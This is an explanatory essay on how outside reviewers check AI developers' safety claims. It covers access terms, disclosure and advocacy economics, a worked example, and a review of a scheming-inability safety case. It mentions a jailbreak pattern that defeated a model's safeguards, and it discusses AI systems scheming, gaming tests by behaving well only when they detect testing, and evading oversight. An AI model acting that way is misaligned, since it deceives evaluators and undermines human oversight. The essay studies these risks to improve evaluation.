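# Constructive and adversarial review of AI developers' safety claims

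## What do outside reviewers of AI safety claims do?

External reviewers do part of the checking of AI developers' safety claims. A reviewer can be any person or organization outside the developer that judges its claims, whether or not they run their own tests. A safety claim is a statement that a model, or the way people use it, keeps a given risk below a given level. Such claims are published by frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The risks are mostly severe ones, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended and people can no longer stop them. Few outsiders can check the claims without help, because the developers hold the models, the test results and the details of training.

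Reviewers can discount a developer's optimism, or they can help the developer gather the evidence that would make its claims credible. A reviewer who only finds fault may leave everyone no better informed about the true risk. A reviewer who helps may end up judging their own work, or may gradually come to share the developer's outlook, a problem that scholars of regulation call capture.

### The claims and where developers make them

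A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests that the developer, and often outsiders, ran on it. A periodic risk report sets out the developer's threat models (its accounts of how harm could occur), evidence and conclusions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries wrote safety cases long before AI companies adopted the idea.

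Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's finding was about the argument, so the risk itself could still have been very low.

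Developers usually claim either that a model cannot do something dangerous, or that it can but safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This follows from how they assess risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, a company first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Checking the first kind of claim requires trying hard to get the model to do the dangerous thing, and checking the second requires attacking the safeguards.

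### The reviewers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models when they pass the previous state of the art, and again after significant changes such as new tools. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is its US counterpart. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which AI models covertly subvert their developers to pursue unintended goals.

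AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings have no special access to companies and grade them using only public information. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recalls in his notes on third-party risk assessment that AI Lab Watch at first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little. He says some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Critics who rely on public information have to decide how to interpret such gaps, which a reviewer with access could ask the company about.

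### Four kinds of outside work

The least intrusive work is critique of the developer's own argument, in which the reviewer reads what the developer wrote and checks whether the conclusion follows. The Frontier Model Forum calls this holistic review and lists the faults it tends to expose: absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence, contrary findings left out, circular reasoning, and too much confidence that attackers lack skill. Reviewers can also be given material that isn't public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's work on the February report drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But documents describe how a safeguard should work, so a reviewer who only reads them may never learn how it performs under stress.

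In a methodology review, outside reviewers assess how a developer plans to test a model, or has tested it, without running the tests themselves. The main example in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, OpenAI retrained them for harm itself. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and records of the test runs, collected their recommendations over several weeks, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had turned others down. Reviewers working this way can notice that a test measures the wrong thing, but they cannot find bugs that appear only when the test runs.

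In independent testing, reviewers work on the model directly, using methods they choose. METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used five tasks, mainly long and difficult ones, to estimate how much the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The results of such tests depend heavily on effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A reviewer who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model's abilities.

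A full independent assessment goes further than a review of the developer's case, because the reviewer builds its own. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR distinguished criticising the evidence Anthropic had presented from a holistic assessment, in which METR would make its own argument for risk or safety. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the two separately among its past work, and separates both from evaluations of single models. Examples of full assessments are METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

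The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work differently, by its relation to what the developer has already done:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own assessment. It includes replication (running the same tests again), methodology review and holistic review.
- **Robustness** examines the same safety claims by other methods, either the assessor's own tests or deliberate attacks on the safeguards.
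- **Supplementation** lends the developer skills or staff it lacks. When OpenAI asked biology experts to try out their own scenarios and score how much a model would help a novice, it was supplementing its internal tests.

This scheme suits the developers who created it because it always starts from the developer's assessment or claims. It doesn't fit a full independent assessment well, because the reviewer may start from a question the developer never answered.

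Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are currently too high-level and imprecise to prove or disprove cleanly, and that third parties should concentrate on producing evidence. Her objection looks right for now about loss of control. It applies less to narrow claims, such as that a given filter blocks a given class of request, which a competent attacker can test in days.

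### What reviewers get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides reviewers' access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. With "black-box" access to the model, a reviewer sends questions and reads answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access lets the reviewer inspect all of the internals and retrain the model. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Time is often short. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments run past 20 business days. A reviewer with limited access can miss a dangerous ability, or overstate one because there is no time to rerun a doubtful test.

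Developers loosened their terms for outside reviewers in the autumn of 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its pilot assessors, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described one of the arrangements. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell far short of its promises. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also for METR, is an example of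 a lighter engagement. The table compares four engagements from September to November 2026.

| Engagement | What the reviewer had | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests Claude Opus 5.5 | Included 10 business days of access to the model | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR signed off the final text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues critique part of a risk report | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
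| METR assesses the speed-up of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing parts |
| Apollo Research works inside OpenAI | Six people for four months, with scoped access to training, evaluations and internal use of models | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work in public |

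Nearly all of this work is subject to confidentiality rules. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Reviewers also withhold information from their own colleagues. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

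### Adversarial and constructive review

An adversarial reviewer starts from doubt, looks for faults, and lowers the weight that readers should give to favourable claims. A constructive reviewer tells the developer what evidence would support a claim and helps to design or gather it.

A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, based on a test of knowledge about pathogens. Either kind of reviewer may notice that the test might measure little beyond general microbiology, a weakness the Frontier Model Forum uses as an illustration. An adversarial reviewer reports that the evidence does not support the claim. A constructive reviewer also suggests evidence that would, perhaps questions about the laboratory steps that experts consider the real bottleneck, and may help write them. This gives the developer a better test, but it also gives the reviewer a stake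 in how that test turns out.

Both constructive and adversarial reviewers attack models to test them. UK AISI found a single pattern of attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says its testing partnerships with UK AISI and CAISI have led to concrete improvements in its systems. A reviewer's verdict doesn't reveal their stance either, since a sceptic who looks hard for faults and finds none will agree with the developer.

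People often confuse a reviewer's stance, constructive or adversarial, with its independence. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, independence means, among other things, that no frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, that no payment depends on the findings, and that the evaluator keeps full editorial control. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still help the developer. METR took no fee for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, agreed with the company's conclusion, and asked questions that helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about training methods. Conversely, a security firm that a developer hires to break its safeguards will attack as hard as it can while depending on the developer for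 its fee.

Constructive and adversarial review can both happen early or late, although constructive review gains more from an early start. The Frontier Model Forum considers methodology review most valuable while the developer can still change the design of its tests, and places holistic review near the end. But an adversarial reviewer can criticize a test plan before anyone runs the test, and a constructive one can suggest better monitoring for a model already on sale. METR has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek after their release, without the company's involvement. The order of events can also affect what the public learns from a review. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

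METR, Apollo and the critics without access cannot block a release. They can publish their findings, within any terms they signed, but the developer decides what to do. A reviewer with the power to block a release may change more with a quiet suggestion than these groups can with a harsh report.

### Three older models

Other fields combine stance, independence, timing and power in more settled ways. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts against written accounting standards, usually after the financial year has ended. The firm then issues an opinion, which can deter lenders and investors if it is unfavourable. Reviewers of AI safety claims have no comparable standards for deciding whether a model is safe enough. The AEF-1 standard, which the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends as an example, sets minimum conditions for conducting an evaluation, such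 as sufficient access.

In scientific peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to researchers in the same field, who judge whether the methods and data support the conclusions. They apply the field's standards for good work, many of them unwritten, and normally see a study only after it has produced results. The editor can accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it, and rejected authors can submit it to another journal.

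Regulatory consultation begins earlier. Before starting a large trial, a drug company can ask the regulator what evidence a later application would need. The law broadly requires that the drug work and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the same agency decides whether the company may sell it. The company therefore has good reason to take the advice, but the agency will have to judge a trial that it helped to shape.

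## How does a reviewer's attitude change the evidence a developer produces?

A drug company plans its trials around what it expects the regulator to ask for, and an AI developer may likewise plan its tests around what it expects its reviewers to ask for. Economists have studied this kind of relationship since at least the early 1980s. In their theories, one party has evidence, or could gather it, and wants a favourable decision whatever the truth is. The other party decides after seeing what the first one shows. A sceptical decision-maker can get more evidence than a trusting one, or less, depending mostly on whether the evidence already exists and, if it doesn't, who pays to gather it.

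### How doubt can force disclosure

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and whose commission rises with the quantity he sells. He may withhold data or be vague, for instance by telling the buyer only that the product reaches some minimum standard, but he may not lie. Milgrom proved that if the buyer takes the salesman's motives into account, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

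Suppose products come in grades A, B, C and D. A salesman with an A proves it, because no other report would sell more. The buyer then knows that a silent salesman has a B at best, so a salesman with a B does better by proving it than by being grouped with the Cs and Ds. The same reasoning then applies to a salesman with a C. Only a salesman with a D gains nothing by speaking, so the buyer can assume that a silent salesman has a D. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

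His formal proof uses a different argument. A salesman can always show all his data, so he never has to let a buyer underrate his product. But a rational buyer's beliefs must be right on average, so if he never underrates a product, he can't overrate one either. The buyer never tests anything, and his doubt has an effect only because the salesman expects it and acts on it.

Many readers of safety claims are less careful than Milgrom's buyer. According to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) distinguishes a sophisticated decision maker, who draws conclusions from what people leave out, from an unsophisticated one, who learns only what people say. The unsophisticated one benefits from hearing several parties with conflicting aims, because a fact that one party would rather hide is often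 one that another wants to reveal. A legislator who doesn't notice that a system card omits an important test is unsophisticated in this sense, and a hostile critic can point out the omission.

Experiments give some reason to think that ordinary readers judge evidence less well than theory predicts. In the laboratory study *Persuasion Bias in Science*, people playing researchers could pick a flattering sample before seeking an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

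### Which conditions hold for AI

Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can check the claims, that reporting costs nothing, and that the buyer can tell when something is missing. AI developers' claims about a single filter usually meet the first condition, but their claims about loss of control are still too vague to check, as Cotra argued.

Developers can also exaggerate, at some risk to their reputations. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, analyse news sources that can misreport the facts but lose more the further they distort them. A very sceptical reader acts only on a very strong claim. A source with bad facts would have to exaggerate greatly to make such a claim and would usually lose too much by doing so, so the reader decides almost as well as if they knew the truth. However, sources with moderately good facts also exaggerate, because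 an honest report would no longer convince the reader. Strong scepticism about AI developers' safety claims could likewise protect readers from the worst claims but make it harder to tell an adequate safety case from an excellent one.

Publishing details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and publishing details of training could help a competitor. An AI developer with good results may therefore have a legitimate reason to keep quiet, and a reader who assumes the worst will sometimes be wrong. This may partly explain why people at Google DeepMind were irritated when AI Lab Watch marked the company down for disclosing little about its security. Developers also have less to lose by staying silent than Milgrom's salesman, who loses sales. A poor grade from a critic does a developer very little harm unless customers, investors or officials act on it.

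The hardest condition to meet is that the reader can detect an omission. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify that the salesman has reported everything he knows. Outsiders usually can't do this with an AI company. If a developer publishes no result for some dangerous ability, it may have run the test and disliked the result, or never run the test. A developer with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Worse, a developer that expects people to accept "we haven't tested that" has a reason not to test.

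Some access agreements partly address this problem. METR had the right to disclose redactions in its October assessment of Anthropic, so readers could at least learn that something had been removed. That right would not help with a test that Anthropic never mentioned to METR; for that, a log of every test the developer runs would help more.

Reviewers may also have more evidence than they can read. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's observations, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen, so he isn't fooled, but he doesn't learn how much worse they are. A reviewer with ten working days and hundreds of pages of results faces a similar limit, which is a good reason for reviewers to choose for themselves which results to examine closely.

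### When a high bar makes the applicant give up

Much of the evidence that would settle an AI safety claim doesn't exist until somebody pays for it. Milgrom's later overview, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), asks whether a seller who pays for testing and reporting will do too much or too little of it.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, work out an answer with drug approval in mind. An applicant pays for research, bit by bit, and everyone sees the results. The applicant profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The approver gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research. At some level of confidence the approver would break even on an immediate approval. This is the probability *q* at which

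*q* × (gain from approving a good product) = (1 − *q*) × (loss from approving a bad one).

If approving an unsafe AI model did thirteen times as much harm as approving a safe one did good, *q* would be 13/14, or about 93%.

Confidence in the product rises and falls as results come in. The applicant continues research until confidence either reaches the approver's threshold or falls so low that the remaining chance of approval no longer justifies the cost. If the approver raises the threshold, approval requires more favorable results, so the applicant gives up sooner after bad ones. Requiring more evidence for approval therefore reduces the evidence produced about products that start badly, including some good products with unlucky early results.

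The standard of evidence depends on which decisions the developer and the reviewer each control. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements and match them to periods in American drug regulation, during which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained power.

| Arrangement | Bar for approval | When the applicant gives up | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | Lowest: the approver just breaks even | Latest | Doctors' voluntary screening of drugs after 1905 |
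| The approver commits to a bar before research starts | In between | In between | FDA after 1962 |
| The approver can always ask for more | Highest | Earliest | FDA after 1938 |

An approver does better by committing to a lower bar than by staying free to ask for more evidence. At the bar it would otherwise choose, the benefit of a little more evidence roughly equals the harm from the delay, so the approver loses almost nothing by lowering the bar slightly. The lower bar leads the applicant to persist through disappointing results, which gives the approver useful information it doesn't pay for. The applicant gains as well. Henry and Ottaviani also describe a refinement by McClellan (2017), in which the approver starts with a high bar and lowers it step by step whenever the applicant is about to quit.

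This is an argument against AI reviewers answering each new test with a new objection, especially when they have no veto. In the theory, an applicant who gives up abandons the product. But METR and Apollo cannot block a release, so a developer that gives up on convincing them can release the model anyway, with less evidence than it would otherwise have gathered.

If the approver is confident enough at the outset, it approves immediately and the applicant does no research. If its initial confidence is too low, the applicant doesn't start, because meeting even the lowest standard the approver could accept would take too much research. The approver's doubt leads the applicant to produce evidence only when its initial confidence is between these extremes.

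*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) is more favorable to demanding reviewers. It studies a committee that a lobbyist tries to persuade, and finds that the lobbyist provides the most information when the most demanding member alone decides. That result may not hold if the lobbyist, like Henry and Ottaviani's applicant, must pay for each further piece of research and can give up.

A lenient bar also lets more bad products through. Henry and Ottaviani show that any arrangement with fewer wrongful rejections has more wrongful approvals. They still find that when research is expensive enough, society does best by giving the applicant control. This conclusion applies poorly to catastrophic AI risks. Their measure of social welfare adds up the payoffs of the applicant and the approver, so harm to everyone else counts only if it lowers the approver's own payoff. An approver whose payoff did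 include that harm would want confidence very close to 100% before approving.

The bar for approval also affects which developers apply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a statistical test that some non-compliant developers pass by luck. If applying costs *C* and approval is worth *R*, every non-compliant developer has reason to apply once the chance of a lucky pass exceeds *C*/*R*. With invented figures of $5 million for *C* and $1 billion for *R*, that threshold is 0.5%. The cost of applying will therefore rarely deter developers of unsafe models, so regulators have to rely on the test to screen them out.

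### Two advocates or one investigator

Courts have a separate lawyer argue each side instead of asking one neutral lawyer to argue both. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an explanation based on how people pay for evidence. The quality of evidence is hard to specify in a contract, but the resulting decision is easy to see, so employers tend to reward investigators according to the decision. This works badly for an investigator who has to look for evidence on both sides.

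In Beniers and colleagues' version, a decision maker can move in direction A, move in direction B, or keep the status quo. For an AI model, A might be looser restrictions and B tighter ones. If there is evidence for only one direction, the decision maker moves that way. If there is evidence for both, it cancels out and the decision maker keeps the status quo, as they would if nobody had found anything.

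Suppose each search has a 60% chance of finding something (the numbers here are invented), and a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves. If he searches on only one side, he earns the bonus 60% of the time. If he searches on both, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search takes more effort and lowers his chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough to make him do it. Suppose instead that there are two advocates, one for each side, and each earns a bonus only when the decision goes her way. If both search, each wins when her search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). An advocate who doesn't search never wins, so a bonus slightly more than four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search.

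With a 30% chance of success, a single investigator will do both searches if the bonus is big enough, but his expected pay is 3.5 times the cost of one search. Two advocates do the same work for twice the cost of one search.

On this account, the public learns more when a developer argues for its model and an adversarial reviewer argues against it than it would from one even-handed assessor. But the theory relies on pay that depends on the outcome, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence forbid payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. An evaluator that meets those conditions needs another motive, such as its mission or its reputation. Reputation may work well, since other experts can read a published review and judge its evidence. But where people can reward good evidence directly, a single investigator no longer loses by looking for evidence on both sides, which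 weakens the case for using advocates.

Honest disagreement may also motivate a reviewer. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2008) consider advisers who want the same thing as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. The more an adviser disagrees, the harder she works to gather information, but the less of it she reveals. They conclude that a decision maker should still pick an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. A reviewer who thinks a developer is badly underestimating a risk may therefore be a good choice, if the terms of the review require them to publish their findings whether or not those findings support their view.

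Without such terms, the main weakness of advocates is that they conceal unhelpful evidence. Beniers and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. In practice, a critic who spends two weeks trying and failing to break a safeguard has found evidence in its favour, which a critic acting purely as an advocate would not report. Advocates may also exaggerate. Sanesi and Vaccari find that a second source with the opposite bias reliably improves a reader's decisions only when that source has enough to lose by misreporting. So critics, too, should have something to lose when they overstate a danger.

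Adding reviewers doesn't always produce more evidence. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) describes a result by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) in which someone seeking advice may prefer a single biased expert to several, because experts in a group each leave the work to the others. OpenAI's four pilot assessors could have this problem if they all studied the same question.

The order in which advocates work also matters. When two advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other can only hope to return the decision to the status quo, so the employer has to reward that outcome too. An advocate can then earn money by doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that letting one advocate finish before the other starts avoids this problem, because the employer can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found. Governments do something similar when spending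 ministries argue for their budgets before the finance ministry attacks them. Safety review often follows the same order, with the developer's case first and the reviewer's criticism second. Taking turns slows the decision, or reduces the amount of searching when time is short, as it often is for AI reviewers.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Before seeing any test results, a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a new AI model is safe. The developer's test passes 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, and this model passes.

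A safe model is 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. This number is the likelihood ratio, and safety engineers use related quantities, called confirmation measures, to weigh the steps of a safety case. The reader multiplies the initial odds of safety, 9 to 1, by this ratio to get 14.25 to 1. The pass raises the probability of safety only from 90% to 93.4%, because most unsafe models pass too.

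A sceptical reviewer now suspects that the developer ran the test twice and reported only the better result. If the two runs were independent, 99.75% of safe models and 84% of unsafe ones would pass at least once. The ratio of these pass rates falls to about 1.2, and the probability that the model is safe falls to 91.4%.

A constructive reviewer instead helps the developer redesign the test so that it still passes 95% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. A safe model is now 9.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the probability of safety to 98.8%. A failure lowers it to 33%, compared with 53% on the original test.

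| Evidence | Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 60% | 1.58 | 93.4% |
| Original test, better of two runs | 84% | 1.2 | 91.4% |
| Redesigned test | 10% | 9.5 | 98.8% |
| Redesigned test, after the developer trains to it | 40% | 2.4 | 95.5% |

If the sceptic's suspicion is correct, 91.4% is the right number and the reader was overconfident before. If it is wrong, the sceptic has discarded some real evidence. Either way, discounting by itself adds no information that could separate a safe model from an unsafe one.

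The reviewer's attitude may still change what the developer does next. Suppose a customer will use the model only above the 93% break-even point from the earlier example. If the customer trusts the original test, a pass is enough, and the developer has no reason to build a better one. If the customer expects selective reporting, the same pass is not enough, and the developer needs stronger evidence to make the sale. Skepticism creates this incentive only if the reviewer's discount depends on the quality of the evidence. A reviewer who would cut every result to a ratio of 1.2, however good the test, gives the developer no reason to improve it.

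The developer also has a reason to resist the better test. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 85 would fail the original test and 135 would fail the redesigned one. The additional 50 are all unsafe, so the public benefits when they fail, but the developer faces a higher chance of an embarrassing result.

The developer might also train its model to pass the redesigned test without making it any safer. If 40% of unsafe models now pass, the ratio drops from 9.5 to 2.4, and a model that passes has a 95.5% probability of being safe. The redesigned test is still better than the original, as long as the reader knows about this training. A reader who doesn't will still believe the probability is 98.8%, and so put the risk at 1.2% when it is really 4.5%. The constructive reviewer's help will then have produced more misplaced confidence than the weak test did, and it takes someone suspicious to notice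 the problem.

If the developer and the reviewer agree on a test in advance, the developer can't selectively report results by quietly dropping a bad one, but it also learns exactly what to train for. One way to avoid this is to agree on the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret from the developer.

The AI model may also game the test without its developer's help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Such a system gains by behaving well during the test and then pursuing its own goals once deployed. In a well-designed test, it cannot tell whether it is being tested or is already in use, so it cannot save its bad behaviour for later. If unsafe models could always tell, they might pass the redesigned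 test as often as safe ones do. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a pass would leave the reader at 90%, where they started.

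## What does fault-finding review uncover, and what does it miss?

Test results support a safety claim only through an argument, and a reviewer can attack that argument using just the published text. Fault-finding therefore needs fewer resources and less goodwill from the developer than any other kind of outside review. It can often show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but rarely how dangerous the system is.

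### Why start by assuming danger

People who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and to read ambiguous evidence the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer's staff are trying to make the strongest argument for safety they can. It recommends assigning opponents to find the gaps. Starting the safety case late makes the bias worse. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), a team that writes its case after finishing the system can no longer use it to improve the design, and feels more pressure to show that the system is safe.

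The official report on the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 named the use of safety cases as a major contributor, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Staff had built up a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of actual safety.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, suggested that safety cases may do harm even if one ignores their cost. They think some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Leveson advises reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. A reviewer who does this is biased in the opposite direction. The bias is deliberate, like that of a lawyer arguing one side in court, so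 nobody should read the reviewer's report as a balanced estimate of the risk.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) turned this attitude into a procedure. They lay out a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Reviewers then search the tree for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step may not hold. Some defeaters undercut a step by showing that the evidence is insufficient or irrelevant, while others rebut it with evidence that the claim is false. For example, a step is undercut if engineers checked their testing equipment only against last year's version of a product, because that check doesn't cover the features they have changed since.

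To judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which combine the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio. One popular measure is

(*P*(evidence if true) − *P*(evidence if false)) / (*P*(evidence if true) + *P*(evidence if false)).

The score is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In the invented example from the previous section, a pass on the developer's original test scores 0.23 and a pass on the redesigned test 0.81. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to exact figures.

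*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes three ways to resolve a defeater. The developer may refute it, and then the original argument stands and the defeater stays on file as a comment. If the defeater is valid, the developer has to change the argument or the system. The developer can also accept it as a residual risk, with a written reason why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. The whole case remains open until the defeater is resolved.

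Reviewers can also build a counter-case, a structured argument that the main claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a separate team, which may think of objections the first team would not. A counter-case is easier to make than a safety case because one strong defeater is enough. They compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness but a defender has to cover them all.

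### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried the procedure on a frontier developer. Their target was a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025. It argues that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and it has two premises:

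1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who wants to reject it has to dispute at least one of them, and the reviewers disputed both.

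Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle too early on one person's view. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so its praise of Assurance 2.0 should carry slightly less weight.

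### What the reviewers found

As worded, the main claim covered every severe harm that a misaligned model might cause, but the argument for it dealt only with scheming. Google DeepMind also hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by one laboratory or by a company of about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Chrome.

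The first premise depends partly on a comparison with human staff. Google DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents that required no stealth, because ordinary controls let a single bad change through. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

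CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. A defender of the safety case could also object that it concerns deliberate sabotage, while both incidents were mistakes. But controls that miss a careless change may well miss a deliberate one. The reviewers also briefly mention Société Générale, where a trader deliberately ran up positions that cost the French bank about €4.9 billion. This case answers both objections, although the trader hid what he was doing, which somewhat supports Google DeepMind's view that stealth matters.

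The reviewers also checked the evidence behind this premise. Google DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" in support of the claim about human staff, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. The diagram cited expert consensus and two sources for the claim that situational awareness is necessary. One of these sources, a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness. Findings like these are among the most reliable results of the review because anyone with the published papers can confirm them.

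For the second premise, the reviewers graded the test evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak | Weak |

The evidence gave moderate support to narrow claims about performance on these tests and only weak support to the claims that a deployment decision would depend on. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests posed the same kind of problem, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They gave no numerical scores because the probabilities would have been too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their understanding but said that its outputs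 were "not directly useful".

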